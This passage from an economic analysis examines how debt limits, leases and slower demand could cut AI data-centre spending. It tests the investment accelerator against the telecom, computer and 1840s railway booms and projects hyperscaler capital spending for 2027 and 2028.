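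CoreWeave has no such cushion. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the companies' filings. In a single quarter, CoreWeave had $2,575 million of revenue and lost $49 million on its operations before paying $640 million of interest, a quarter of its revenue. In the same quarter, Amazon's cloud business earned an operating profit of 39.3% of revenue, and Google's 35.5%. Lenders charged CoreWeave 9.12% on debt backed by its customers' contracts.

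Minsky later sorted borrowers into three groups. Hedge borrowers can pay interest and principal from income, speculative borrowers can pay only the interest, and Ponzi borrowers have to borrow more or sell assets even to pay the interest. *Minsky's moment*, an essay in The Economist, explains that the last two groups make a financial system fragile, because a fall in asset values forces the most indebted companies to sell first.

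CoreWeave is in the Ponzi group when judged by operating profit, though the term doesn't imply fraud here. But its operating loss includes depreciation, which uses no cash in the quarter, so its cash income may still cover the interest. Whether it can also repay the principal depends on how long its chips keep earning good rents. A hyperscaler with the same chips could cover a bad year with income from advertising or online shopping.

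### When lenders cap debt at a multiple of revenue

Suppose a neocloud's lenders let it owe up to three times its annual revenue, and it always borrows the maximum. After running costs and interest, it keeps 30% of its revenue in cash. It can therefore spend

budget = 3 × rise in revenue + 0.3 × revenue

A multiple of three is plausible. If CoreWeave paid 9.12% on all its debt, its interest bill would imply that it owed about $28 billion, or 2.7 times its annualised revenue.

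Last year the company's revenue doubled from $5 billion to $10 billion. Its debt limit rose from $15 billion to $30 billion, so it borrowed $15 billion, added $3 billion of its own cash and spent $18 billion. This year's budget depends on how fast revenue grows:

| Revenue growth this year | Revenue, $ billion | New borrowing | Own cash | Budget | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 30 | 6 | 36 | +100% |
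| 60% | 16 | 18 | 4.8 | 22.8 | +27% |
| 40% | 14 | 12 | 4.2 | 16.2 | −10% |
| 20% | 12 | 6 | 3.6 | 9.6 | −47% |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −83% |

The budget falls if revenue grows by less than 45%. When demand alone determined purchases, the threshold was 37.5% growth in desired capacity, assuming that the stock of equipment had been doubling, a quarter wore out each year and prices were constant. If revenue and desired capacity both grow by 40%, the company wants to buy 4% more equipment than last year, but its lenders' rule cuts its budget by 10%, so its purchases fall.

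This can happen without any change in desired capacity. Suppose the company expected revenue of $16 billion but earned only $14 billion because a data centre was late. Customers still want the capacity and will pay for it next year, but the company's budget is $6.6 billion smaller, or $3.30 for every dollar of missing revenue. So the company opens less capacity the following year, which can hold back its revenue again.

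A company that pays for everything from its own cash, spending say 30% of its revenue, can raise its budget whenever revenue grows, even by 1%. If it instead borrows up to a limit, its investment depends mainly on the change in revenue. This is itself an accelerator, and it works even if the company has a long waiting list. Hyperscalers move towards this rule as they spend more than they earn, though their lenders are much less strict.

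Lenders can also change the multiple. If they lower it from 3 to 2.5, the company's limit at 60% revenue growth falls from $48 billion to $40 billion. It can then borrow $10 billion and spend $14.8 billion, 18% less than last year. At a multiple of 2, it could spend only $6.8 billion. A forecast that holds the multiple constant therefore leaves out much of the risk.

This example treats the debt limit as a single rule, but actual loan agreements have many rules. Some lenders count signed contracts instead of current revenue, which allows a company to borrow before its data centre opens. Under these agreements, the slowdown affects the company's budget when customers sign fewer contracts, possibly a year or more before revenue weakens.

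### Repayment dates, leases and separate vehicles

When a debt falls due can matter more than its size. In the example, the company starts this year owing $30 billion. If a third of that falls due and no one will refinance it, the company needs $10 billion, more than twice the $4.2 billion of cash it keeps at 40% revenue growth. It would have to sell assets, sell new shares or default.

Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius took out a 364-day loan from Citi while the high-yield bond market, where riskier companies borrow, waited for the US midterm elections. Such bridge loans are cheap to arrange if a longer loan soon replaces them, but they give a company less than a year for credit conditions to improve.

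Leases postpone costs too. A company that rents a data centre doesn't need to borrow for the building, but once the building opens it has to pay the rent whether or not its own customers need the space. Suppose a company has $100 billion of cash before paying $10 billion in rent. The next year its cash before rent grows 10% to $110 billion, but newly opened buildings raise its rent to $25 billion. That leaves $85 billion for its own construction, 6% less than the year before. This may not reduce the industry's spending, because the landlord has already spent money on the leased buildings.

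US technology companies' commitments to data-centre leases reached a record $850 billion in early 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg chart that the user beep reposted on a discussion site. Microsoft accounted for about $197 billion and Meta for about $183 billion. An anonymous repost is weak evidence for exact numbers, but the total is consistent with the Bank of England's broader estimate that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments slightly exceed $4 trillion.

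According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the $4 trillion includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt, so it is not all borrowed money. A guarantee may never cost anything. A promise to buy chips next year is also part of next year's capital spending, so adding the $4 trillion to a spending forecast would count some purchases twice.

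Companies often arrange these commitments through special purpose vehicles, separate companies that each borrow to build one project. The vehicle owns the data centre and owes the debt, while the hyperscaler signs a lease or promises to cover losses. This keeps the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. But if the project fails, the hyperscaler may still have to pay, probably when its own business is also doing badly. A cash-flow forecast should therefore include the rent as a certain cost and test what happens if guarantees fall due in the same year.

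### The cut to neocloud forecasts

In early December 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). The forecast covers companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and IREN. The cut averages $129 billion a year, which is 16% of what the five largest builders plan to spend in 2026.

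The new total still averages $189 billion a year, compared with Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $38 billion for four neoclouds and xAI in 2025, so it is not a forecast that spending will fall. Yam News reports in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence expects neoclouds and hyperscalers together to raise spending by about 40% in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028.

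High Treasury yields, weaker high-yield credit, permit problems and construction delays were the main reasons for the cut. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, also said that nearly all the conditions behind the neoclouds' expansion before mid-2026 had since weakened. He listed accelerating demand, easy financing and early power contracts among those conditions, so demand may have played some part, but slower capability growth wasn't among the reasons.

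Other companies may also replace the lost spending. If a neocloud can't finance a data centre that Microsoft wanted to rent, Microsoft may build one itself and buy the chips out of its own budget. Forecasters who subtract the full $129 billion a year from total AI spending assume that no one else will meet that demand.

### Tight credit as a cause and as an outside shock

Credit is part of the mechanism when the boom itself makes lenders more cautious. This happens when companies build up debt, as in Minsky's model, when new chips reduce the value of the older chips used as collateral, or when slower revenue growth reduces how much a company can borrow. Interest rates can also be part of the mechanism. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be raising global real interest rates by increasing the demand for capital.

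Other causes come from outside the boom. The Bank attributes the rise in UK bond yields mainly to higher expected policy rates, which reflect energy prices as well as resilient growth. Conflict in the Middle East has raised those energy prices. New US limits on chip exports are meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. DIGITIMES reports in *中國客戶成放貸詛咒* (2026) that the limits have made it harder for neoclouds to get loans. Such a rule would have hurt neoclouds at any stage of the boom.

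As with demand, one can tell the two apart by repeating the calculation without the outside event. In the example with a multiple of three, each percentage point on the company's interest rate eventually costs it 3% of revenue, or a tenth of the cash it keeps. If higher energy prices raise interest rates by two points, the cause is exogenous, but the company loses a fifth of that cash only because it borrowed so much during the boom. With debt equal to half its revenue, it would lose about a thirtieth.

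In the autumn of 2026, credit to neoclouds tightened while METR's measure of capability was growing faster than before, so credit can tighten without a slowdown in capability growth.

A slowdown in capability could cause a squeeze by itself if it slows revenue growth and lenders keep the multiple at three. Spending can then fall even if lenders are as willing to lend as before. If lenders also lower the multiple because they have lost faith in AI, spending falls further, but the slowdown is no longer the only cause. A forecast should calculate the two cases separately, because only the first can be worked out from revenue without guessing lenders' opinions.

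### Why spending might hold up

The largest builders can pay for most of their plans without borrowing. They also have varied sources of income and established access to bond markets. Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud* contrasts this with the neoclouds' need to prove themselves each time they expand. If a credit squeeze stopped every neocloud from building, most of the industry's spending would still continue.

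Neoclouds have signed contracts as well. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, but also finds that neoclouds spend far more cash than they take in. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) notes that companies renting out chips reported customers lined up for years while analysts were lowering their spending forecasts. ABI Research's *Hyperscalers Tap Neoclouds to Run Internal AI Workloads* argues that long contracts with hyperscalers make neoclouds' income more predictable and should let them borrow more cheaply.

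The value of these contracts depends on the customers' ability to pay. A contract with Microsoft is close to a guarantee, while one with an AI developer that needs new investment to pay its bills is much weaker.

Some stronger companies now lend their credit to weaker ones. Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated market note, describes a $5.25 billion bond sale by the data-centre developer TeraWulf for a site in Kentucky. Anthropic will rent the site under 20-year leases worth about $19 billion, and Google has agreed to cover the rent until Anthropic has a strong credit rating. This sale and a smaller one by Applied Digital reopened the market for high-yield AI bonds on 7 December after two months. On the same day, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion in its shares, as 中财网 reported. Neoclouds could therefore still raise money,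 at least if they had a strong guarantor or willing shareholders.

Private credit funds are also less likely than banks to face a sudden rush of withdrawals. Most lock in their investors' money for about four to eight years, so they don't have to sell loans quickly when investors become nervous. But they can still refuse to make new loans, and a company that has to borrow for every expansion would then have to stop expanding.

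Feeley expects that if some neoclouds fail, companies with strong balance sheets will buy their sites, mainly for the power connections. The data centres would then keep running and customers would lose little. Chip makers would benefit much less, because a company that takes over 10,000 working chips from a bankrupt neocloud needs to order fewer new ones.

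## Checking the model against earlier investment booms

American telecommunications companies spent $47 billion on capital equipment in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002 (Doms 2004, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco). This spending peaked at about 1.2% of US GDP, according to Smith (2025), *Will data centers crash the economy?* The five largest AI builders plan to spend about twice that share of GDP in 2026, though some of this will be outside the US.

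If the accelerator started this collapse, growth in demand should have slowed shortly before companies cut their spending.

### Traffic that was supposed to double every three months

The head of Level 3, a company building a national fibre-optic network, said Internet traffic would double every three to four months, or grow 8- to 16-fold a year. Many others repeated the claim, including a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator.

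The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months had been true for a short time. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, estimates that US backbone traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, then slowed in 1997 to roughly doubling each year. If traffic had doubled every three months from about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Odlyzko estimates that actual traffic was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month. Other estimates of growth are as high as fourfold a year, still well below the claimed rate.

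The Internet was also a small part of the traffic on long-distance networks. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* gives shares and growth rates for the end of 1997. The last column below projects those growth rates forward four years.

| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
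| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

The projected total is four times the 1997 level, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of how much demand actually grew. The total's annual growth rate rises from 33% in the first year to 51% in the fourth, because the fastest-growing part becomes a larger share. If these rates held, demand was growing faster in 2001, when spending collapsed, than at the start of the boom.

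Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre fivefold. New equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand raised the capacity of each fibre about 100-fold, so potential capacity grew 500-fold, though companies hadn't installed the electronics to use most of it. Doms gives a lower figure for the best equipment, a 20-fold gain between 1996 and 2000, but even that far exceeds the growth in demand. In the terms used earlier for AI computing, efficiency grew much faster than use, so rapid technical progress made the excess capacity worse.

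Growth in traffic also brought in little money. Odlyzko calculates that transporting all US backbone traffic cost about $2 billion a year at late 2002 prices. His figures therefore can't rule out that demand slowed in dollars but not in data.

Some of the overbuilding made sense for each company. Doms points out that extra strands cost little while a trench is open, and that a network reaching twenty cities is worth more than two networks reaching ten each. But companies also raced to finish before their rivals. The number of firms with national fibre networks rose from four in 1990 to ten in 2000, and the number of long-haul carriers serving Chicago rose from about five in 1990 to twenty by the end of the boom. Like the shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's study, the fibre companies seem to have paid too little attention to what their competitors were building.

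The boom itself began partly with an outside event, when Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study, argues that changes in regulation and technology made forecasts of the market highly uncertain and, in the end, highly inaccurate.

### What fell first

Traffic growth slowed in 1997, the year Couper and colleagues say the boom began. The Nasdaq share index peaked in March 2000 and lost about half its value by the end of that year. Business spending on equipment and software started to decline in mid-2000, according to the New York Fed study *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* (McCarthy 2004). Telecom companies still spent a record amount in 2000 as a whole, then cut spending by about 25% in 2001 and by nearly half in 2002. Global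 Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002.

The slowdown in traffic came about three years too early to be the immediate cause. A better explanation is that builders had ordered for demand that never arrived, as in the earlier example where they expected 80% growth and got 40%, and that investors lost confidence before most builders did.

The accelerator does help to explain how far spending fell. McCarthy finds that in 2000 telephone companies invested an amount equal to almost 33% of their equipment stock, against a normal rate of about 18%. He assumes that 15% wears out each year. The stock was therefore growing by about 18%, and the threshold formula gives

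0.18 × (1 − 0.15) / 1.18 = 13%

Gross investment would fall if the companies wanted their stock to grow by less than 13% the next year. It would fall by 36% if they returned to their old growth rate of 3%, and by 46% if they wanted no growth. By 2002 it had actually fallen by 60%. At constant prices, that implies they let their stock shrink by about 4% in 2002, as companies with too much equipment would. This is a rough check, because McCarthy's rates and Doms's dollar figures cover slightly different groups of companies.

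McCarthy also calculates that real profits in the telephone industry would have had to grow by 8.7% to 10.1% a year after 2000 to justify that year's spending. They had been growing by 3.5% a year, and he considers the higher rates extraordinary for such a mature industry.

Debt made it harder for companies to wait for demand to catch up. Noam (2006) puts the industry's debt at more than $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion. McCarthy adds that communications companies had overpaid for wireless licences. But these studies contain no estimate of how much the same companies would have cut investment if they had owed nothing, so the effect of debt can't be separated from that of excess capacity.

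The multiplier probably played a smaller part. Investment in information technology (IT: computers, software and communications equipment) added about three quarters of a percentage point to US growth in 2000 and subtracted 0.4 points in 2001. That was a large loss for the economy, but only some of it fed back into lower demand for networks. The clearest feedback loop ran through the dot-coms, Internet start-ups that bought equipment and bandwidth with investors' money. Doms roughly estimates their share of the fall in IT spending between 2000 and 2002 at 7.5% by one method and 13% by another, but he attributes more than two thirds of the 2001 fall to telecom companies.

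### Did slower technical progress end the computer boom?

The computer industry provides a closer parallel to slower capability growth, because technical progress in several areas slowed at about the time that spending collapsed. Doms reports that the speed of Intel's processors rose by 72% a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 34% a year after that. Computer prices had been falling by 21% a year in the late 1990s, and from 2000 to 2003 they fell by 14%. Progress in fibre-optic equipment also slowed, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by almost 60% a year until early 2004.

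The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a model of the economy that can be used to judge whether the slowdown was enough. In the model, investment in IT depends largely on the yearly cost of owning equipment:

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + rate of ageing − yearly price change)

Suppose a computer costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5%, the computer loses 10% of its value each year to ageing, and computer prices fall by 20% a year. Owning it for a year costs $350. If prices fall by only 14%, owning it costs $290, because it keeps more of its value. But a new computer next year costs $860 instead of $800, and over time companies buy fewer computers than if prices had kept falling by 20%.

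From 1994 to 1998, the model predicted that real IT investment would grow by an average of 24.4% a year, and it grew by 25.2%. For 2001 the model predicted a rise of 7.9%, but investment fell by 7.8%. Doms also cites a simulation in which a change in the path of IT prices took several years to have a large effect. Slower progress after 2000 therefore can't explain much of such a sudden fall. In 2003 real IT investment grew by 20%, although processors were still improving more slowly than in the boom.

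This is evidence against the idea that a moderate slowdown in technology can cause a downturn by itself. It is only one case, though, and the slowdown was much milder than a halt. Computers also had many uses that didn't depend on next year's computers being better, while AI developers have promised investors abilities that their models don't yet have.

The rush to replace old software and hardware that might fail on 1 January 2000 isn't enough to explain the fall either. Companies that bought early would have bought less later, but Doms finds that this work accounted for only about $8 billion of the $305 billion that businesses spent on IT in 1998, its peak year.

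### The British railways of the 1840s

Railway investment in Britain reached about £44 million in 1847, nearly as much as the national government's budget. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) equates this share of GDP to more than $1 trillion in the United States in 2010. That is about 7% of GDP, a far larger share than AI investment today.

Share prices fell first. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that an index of railway shares lost 64% of its value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Parliament's approvals of new lines, the closest equivalent to orders, kept rising for a year after share prices peaked, from 2,700 miles in 1845 to 4,538 in 1846. Approvals then fell by 70% in 1847 and were down to 8 miles in 1850. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices.

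Multiplying Odlyzko's figures for miles in service by revenue per mile gives the industry's total revenue.

| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile, £ | Total revenue, £ million | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | 3,280 | 7.3 | |
| 1845 | 2,536 | 3,470 | 8.8 | 20% |
| 1846 | 3,142 | 3,300 | 10.4 | 18% |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 2,870 | 11.3 | 9% |
| 1848 | 5,127 | 2,560 | 13.1 | 16% |
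| 1849 | 5,996 | 2,100 | 12.6 | −4% |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 2,080 | 13.8 | 9% |

Investors were already selling when revenue was growing by 18% a year. Revenue growth slowed in 1847, when spending peaked, and revenue didn't fall until 1849. Slower demand may have deepened the slump in building, but it didn't start the fall in share prices.

The mistake was about the capital-output ratio as well as demand. Promoters had promised that each mile would cost about £20,000 and earn £2,000 a year, so each pound of yearly revenue would need £10 of capital. The new lines cost 50–100% more than that and mostly earned £1,000–1,500 a mile, so each pound of yearly revenue needed £20–40 of capital.

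Railway building continued long after investors lost enthusiasm. In 1850 companies still spent more than in any year before 1845, because a finished line would earn a small return and an abandoned one would earn nothing. Investors had also bought shares in instalments, according to the website *Railway Mania*, so those who had paid the first instalment still owed the rest. Half-built data centres could keep AI construction going in the same way, but chip orders are easier to cancel than railway construction.

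An earlier railway boom in the 1830s, about half as large, also ended in a collapse of share prices. A few years later the lines begun in that boom were making money, and investors concluded that the collapse had been premature. Odlyzko thinks this experience encouraged the mistakes of the 1840s. The 1830s boom also shows that a crash in spending or share prices doesn't prove that companies have built too much.

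By 1873, American railways had borrowed heavily to build. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how companies failed when they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Their failure brought down one of New York's largest banks. A shortage of credit helped cause the American collapse, whereas in Britain the shortage followed two years of falling share prices.

### What happens to growth when a boom ends

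Aldasoro and colleagues compared the AI boom with six earlier ones: commercial property in Japan, mining in Australia, oil in Canada, two oil booms in the United States and American technology in the 1990s. On average, GDP growth in the year after a boom was more than one percentage point below its average during the boom. The largest slowdown followed the technology boom, even though the Japanese and Australian booms were several times as large relative to GDP.

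They also found little sign that investment booms raise growth over the following five years, even when new technology drives them.

That comparison used data up to mid-2025, when AI investment was about 1% of US GDP. The rise in IT investment in the 1990s was twice as large. Based on the five largest builders' plans for 2026, which include spending abroad, the increase since 2022 is now almost 2% of GDP, close to the 1990s rise.

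The one-point slowdown shouldn't be read as the effect of an investment bust, because growth would have slowed even if investment had only levelled off. The end of a boom is also easy to date only in hindsight, and investment tends to peak just before a recession, whatever causes the recession. The second American oil boom, for instance, ended when world oil prices collapsed in 2014. The average is a rough guide to the size of the slowdown that might accompany a fall in AI spending, but not to what would start one.

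### Early tests of the accelerator

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen built some of the first statistical models of whole economies, covering the United States and the Netherlands between the wars and Britain from 1870 to 1914. His *Critical Remarks on Some Business-Cycle Theories* (1942) used them to test the accelerator and found that it explained short-run changes in investment poorly.

If investment is proportional to the growth of demand, it should peak when demand is growing fastest. In a smooth wave, that happens a quarter of a cycle before demand peaks, or two years before in an eight-year cycle. Tinbergen found no such lead. Investment also rose and fell by at most half as much as the accelerator required. An equation based on profits, with a delay of about a year, fitted the data much better. He thought the accelerator failed partly because companies often have idle capacity and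 partly because they can't quickly get rid of equipment when demand drops. He accepted that it holds over long periods, where he considered it almost a tautology.

These results count against a rigid accelerator, in which companies adjust their equipment at once. They are much less damaging to the flexible version that Hollis Chenery and Leendert Koyck developed in the 1950s, in which companies close only part of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which they close it, and let the desired stock rise and fall in a wave lasting T years. Net investment then swings by a fraction of what the rigid accelerator requires:

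λ / √(λ² + (2π/T)²)

With λ at one third and T at eight years, the fraction is 0.39. Investment also comes about a year and a half later than the rigid accelerator predicts, so the two-year lead shrinks to about six months. A slow accelerator would therefore produce much of what Tinbergen saw.

For AI, the speed of adjustment therefore matters as much as the capital-output ratio. A builder that takes three years to respond to a change in demand will hardly adjust its investment after one weak quarter. Servers allow faster responses than the factories in Tinbergen's data did, though data-centre buildings may not.

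### Later comparisons

Economists later tested the accelerator against two main rival theories. One explains investment by the cost of owning equipment, as in the Federal Reserve's model, and the other, Tobin's q, explains it by share prices. Peter Clark compared several such equations on American data in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* in 1979 and concluded that output was the main determinant of business investment. Robert Chirinko's 1993 survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature* similarly found that investment responded much more to quantities such as output and sales than to interest rates and other prices.

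None of the models explained the 2001 bust well, and the cost-of-capital model got the direction wrong. McCarthy had earlier found that share prices couldn't explain the boom and bust either, although he thinks cheap share capital may have helped some industries to invest. GDP growth and investment moved together over time, but he found little relationship between the two across industries, which counts against the accelerator.

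Past overspending was a better guide to which industries would cut investment. Among 54 industries, those with the highest investment rates between 1996 and 2000 generally made the largest cuts in 2001. McCarthy suggests that companies in these industries either had too much equipment or had lowered their forecasts, but he can't tell which from his data. Either would be a change in the desired capital stock that a forecaster looking only at current sales would have missed.

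### Do booms and busts keep themselves going?

Paul Beaudry, Dana Galizia and Franck Portier revived the case for self-sustaining cycles in *Putting the Cycle Back into Business Cycle Analysis*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Economists usually look for cycles lasting between one and a half and eight years. Beaudry, Galizia and Portier also looked for slightly longer ones, and found that American employment and other series tend to rise and fall in cycles of about nine or ten years.

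Their explanation differs from Samuelson's. When some people spend more, others are less likely to lose their jobs, so lenders charge them less for the risk and they spend more too. The boom ends because people have accumulated enough houses, cars and other durable goods. In the version that best fits the data, the economy follows a limit cycle like Goodwin's, so it keeps fluctuating even without shocks. Shocks only make the cycle irregular.

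The evidence for a regular period is limited, since seventy years of data contain only about seven cycles of this length. Clive Granger reported in 1966 that economic series typically show no peak of this kind. Even a genuine peak wouldn't show that the cycle sustains itself, because damped cycles that shocks keep renewing, as in Samuelson's equation, also have a typical length. The case for a self-sustaining cycle therefore depends on the estimated model, which includes assumptions about how lenders and households behave. That model also describes a whole economy, so an AI investment cycle would need its own evidence, and there has been only one AI boom so far.

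### Why correlation isn't enough

Investment and output growth would move together even without an accelerator. Suppose companies choose investment for reasons unrelated to demand, other spending is always 50, and the multiplier is two, so income is twice the sum of investment and other spending.

| Year | Investment | Income | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 120 | |
| 2 | 12 | 124 | +4 |
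| 3 | 14 | 128 | +4 |
| 4 | 11 | 122 | −6 |
| 5 | 9 | 118 | −4 |

Investment averages 13 in the years when income grows and 10 in the years when it shrinks. The correlation between investment and the change in income is 0.76. An economist who fitted an accelerator to these numbers would find one, even though all the causation runs from investment to income.

A third factor can also move both investment and consumption. If banks lend less, companies invest less and households buy less, and the figures again look like an accelerator. Companies that expect good times may invest before sales rise, which makes investment appear to cause growth that the companies only anticipated. Timing doesn't show which one drives the cycle either, because under the accelerator investment peaks before consumption even though consumption is the cause. Tinbergen noted that some economists took investment's lead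 as proof that it drives the cycle because it seemed to move first.

A more convincing test needs a change in demand unrelated to investment. For AI, that means checking whether builders change their orders after customers who don't earn their money from the boom, such as hospitals or insurers, speed up or slow down their purchases. Total cloud revenue isn't suitable because it includes what AI developers pay with money from chip makers and cloud companies.

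### Telling the causes apart

The three causes are easiest to tell apart early in a downturn. After a few months, profits and share prices are falling and lenders are nervous, whatever the original cause. Share prices are the least reliable sign because investors try to anticipate all three causes. In telecoms and the British railways, share prices fell first, while demand was still growing strongly, which fits a collapse of beliefs better than an accelerator downturn. But telecoms already had far more capacity than it needed, so investors had good reason to change their beliefs.

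The table shows what each cause would do first, before it sets off the others. Demand here means purchases by customers outside the boom.

| | Accelerator downturn | Credit shock | Collapse of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand growth | Slows before orders fall, but may stay positive | Little change at first | Little change at first |
| Capacity use | Falls, or stays high only because owners cut rents | Stays high, with customers still waiting | Stays high unless companies had already overbuilt |
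| Supplier orders | Fall after demand slows, with makers of chip-making tools hit early | Fall first from companies that depend on borrowing | Fall even from companies with plenty of cash, starting with projects not yet begun |
| Loan spreads | Widen after revenue or orders disappoint | Widen before orders fall | Widen as share prices fall or soon after |
| Share prices | Fall when investors see or expect slower sales | Fall most for heavily indebted companies | Fall before orders do, including for companies with little debt |

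## Applying the method to 2027 and 2028

Company accounts don't show what AI equipment would cost to replace, so a forecaster has to estimate the stock from past spending. Wachter and Wachter start with a stock of $620 billion for the five largest builders in 2022. Each year, the forecaster subtracts 25% of the stock for wear and adds that year's spending.

| Year | Spending, $ billion | Stock at end of year | Growth of the stock |
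|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 620 | |
| 2023 | 150 | 615 | −1% |
| 2024 | 226 | 687 | 12% |
| 2025 | 381 | 896 | 30% |
| 2026 | 755 | 1,427 | 59% |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 2,160 | 51% |

The spending figure for 2027 is the least certain. No company had issued a forecast for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated each company's spending from its contracts, leases and revenue targets. Their estimates were $285 billion for Amazon, $255 billion for Alphabet, $250 billion for Microsoft, $195 billion for Meta and $105 billion for Oracle.

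In 2028, replacing a quarter of the $2,160 billion stock will cost $540 billion. If companies spend $1,090 billion again, they have $550 billion left for expansion, about 25% of the stock. If the desired stock grows more slowly than this threshold rate, spending falls.

The next table shows spending in 2028 for three growth rates and three rates of wear. The starting stock also changes with the rate of wear, because the $155 billion spent in 2022 has to equal replacement.

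| Growth of the stock in 2028 | 15% wears out | 25% wears out | 35% wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1,480 billion | $1,400 billion | $1,410 billion |
| 10% | $670 billion | $760 billion | $850 billion |
| 0% | $400 billion | $540 billion | $660 billion |
| Threshold | 26% | 25% | 23% |

With 25% wear, spending rises by 29% if the stock grows by 40%, falls by 31% if it grows by 10%, and halves if it doesn't grow. The rate of wear hardly changes the growth rate below which spending falls. Slower wear leaves companies with a larger stock, so each percentage point of growth costs more, but they also have less to replace. The rate of wear has a much larger effect on the depth of a slump. If the stock stops growing, spending falls by 63% with 15% wear and by 40% with 35% wear.

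Faster spending growth in 2027 raises the threshold for 2028. With 2026 spending at about $795 billion, as in the October plans, the threshold is 22% if spending grows by 25% in 2027 and 29% if it grows by 60%.

The required growth also depends on prices. To keep dollar spending level, the stock of computing has to grow by 31% if a given amount of computing costs 10% less in 2028, but only by 21% if it costs 10% more. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Morgan Stanley's favorite AI stock is 92% exposed* that Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to about $220 billion mostly because memory had become more expensive, without planning to build more.

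### What forecasters expect

Morgan Stanley expects the four largest hyperscalers' data-centre spending to grow by about 60% in 2027 but only 12% in 2028, according to 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026). The bank blames the slowdown on shortages of chips, land, power and labour, and says companies have already built ahead for demand in 2027 to 2029 (华尔街见闻, *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, 2026). It doesn't expect AI demand to have peaked by then.

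JPMorgan expects spending to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off in 2028. 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026) reports that the bank sees debt markets nearing their capacity, so companies will have to pay for more of the construction from their own cash. Finance is the main limit the bank describes, though the bank doesn't attribute the whole plateau to it.

Of these forecasters, only Capital Economics predicts a fall in spending. Its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, doubts that revenue will justify the spending. 卞 (2026), in *美股抛售尚未到头？*, reports her calculation that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030, or about 78% a year. She thinks this is possible only if AI displaces existing companies and workers much faster than it has so far. She expects spending to fall by about 10% in 2028 but stay high afterwards, because companies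 have to replace old equipment and don't want to fall behind rivals.

UBS expects a milder version of the same slowdown, according to *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026). This report includes 2027 totals from Goldman Sachs and TrendForce but no 2028 totals from either.

| Forecaster | Companies covered | 2026, $ billion | 2027, $ billion | 2028 |
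|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | 673 | 840 | +6% |
| Morgan Stanley, September | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | 917 | 1,470 | +12% |
| Morgan Stanley, October | Hyperscalers and AI cloud companies, with leases | 980 | 1,580 | +14% |
| TrendForce, October | Nine American and Chinese providers | 957 | 1,530 | |
| Capital Economics, November | Hyperscalers | 800 | 1,000 or more | −10% |
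| Goldman Sachs, November | Hyperscalers | | 1,200 | |
| JPMorgan, November | AI industry | | 1,400 | About level |

The totals differ partly because they measure different things, so growth rates are easier to compare than dollar amounts. Morgan Stanley's October figure for 2027 includes about $195 billion of data-centre leases, and TrendForce's total includes Chinese companies. The bank's figure of $917 billion for four companies in 2026 probably includes leases too, since it is well above the $720–740 billion in capital spending that those companies plan.

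With a stock of $2,160 billion, Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 12% rise requires the stock to grow by 32% in 2028. UBS's 6% rise requires 28%, a plateau requires 25%, and even Capital Economics' 10% fall requires rapid growth of 20%. The most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts therefore differ by about 11 percentage points on how much more equipment companies will want, which is a small difference when the stock is growing by more than 50% a year.

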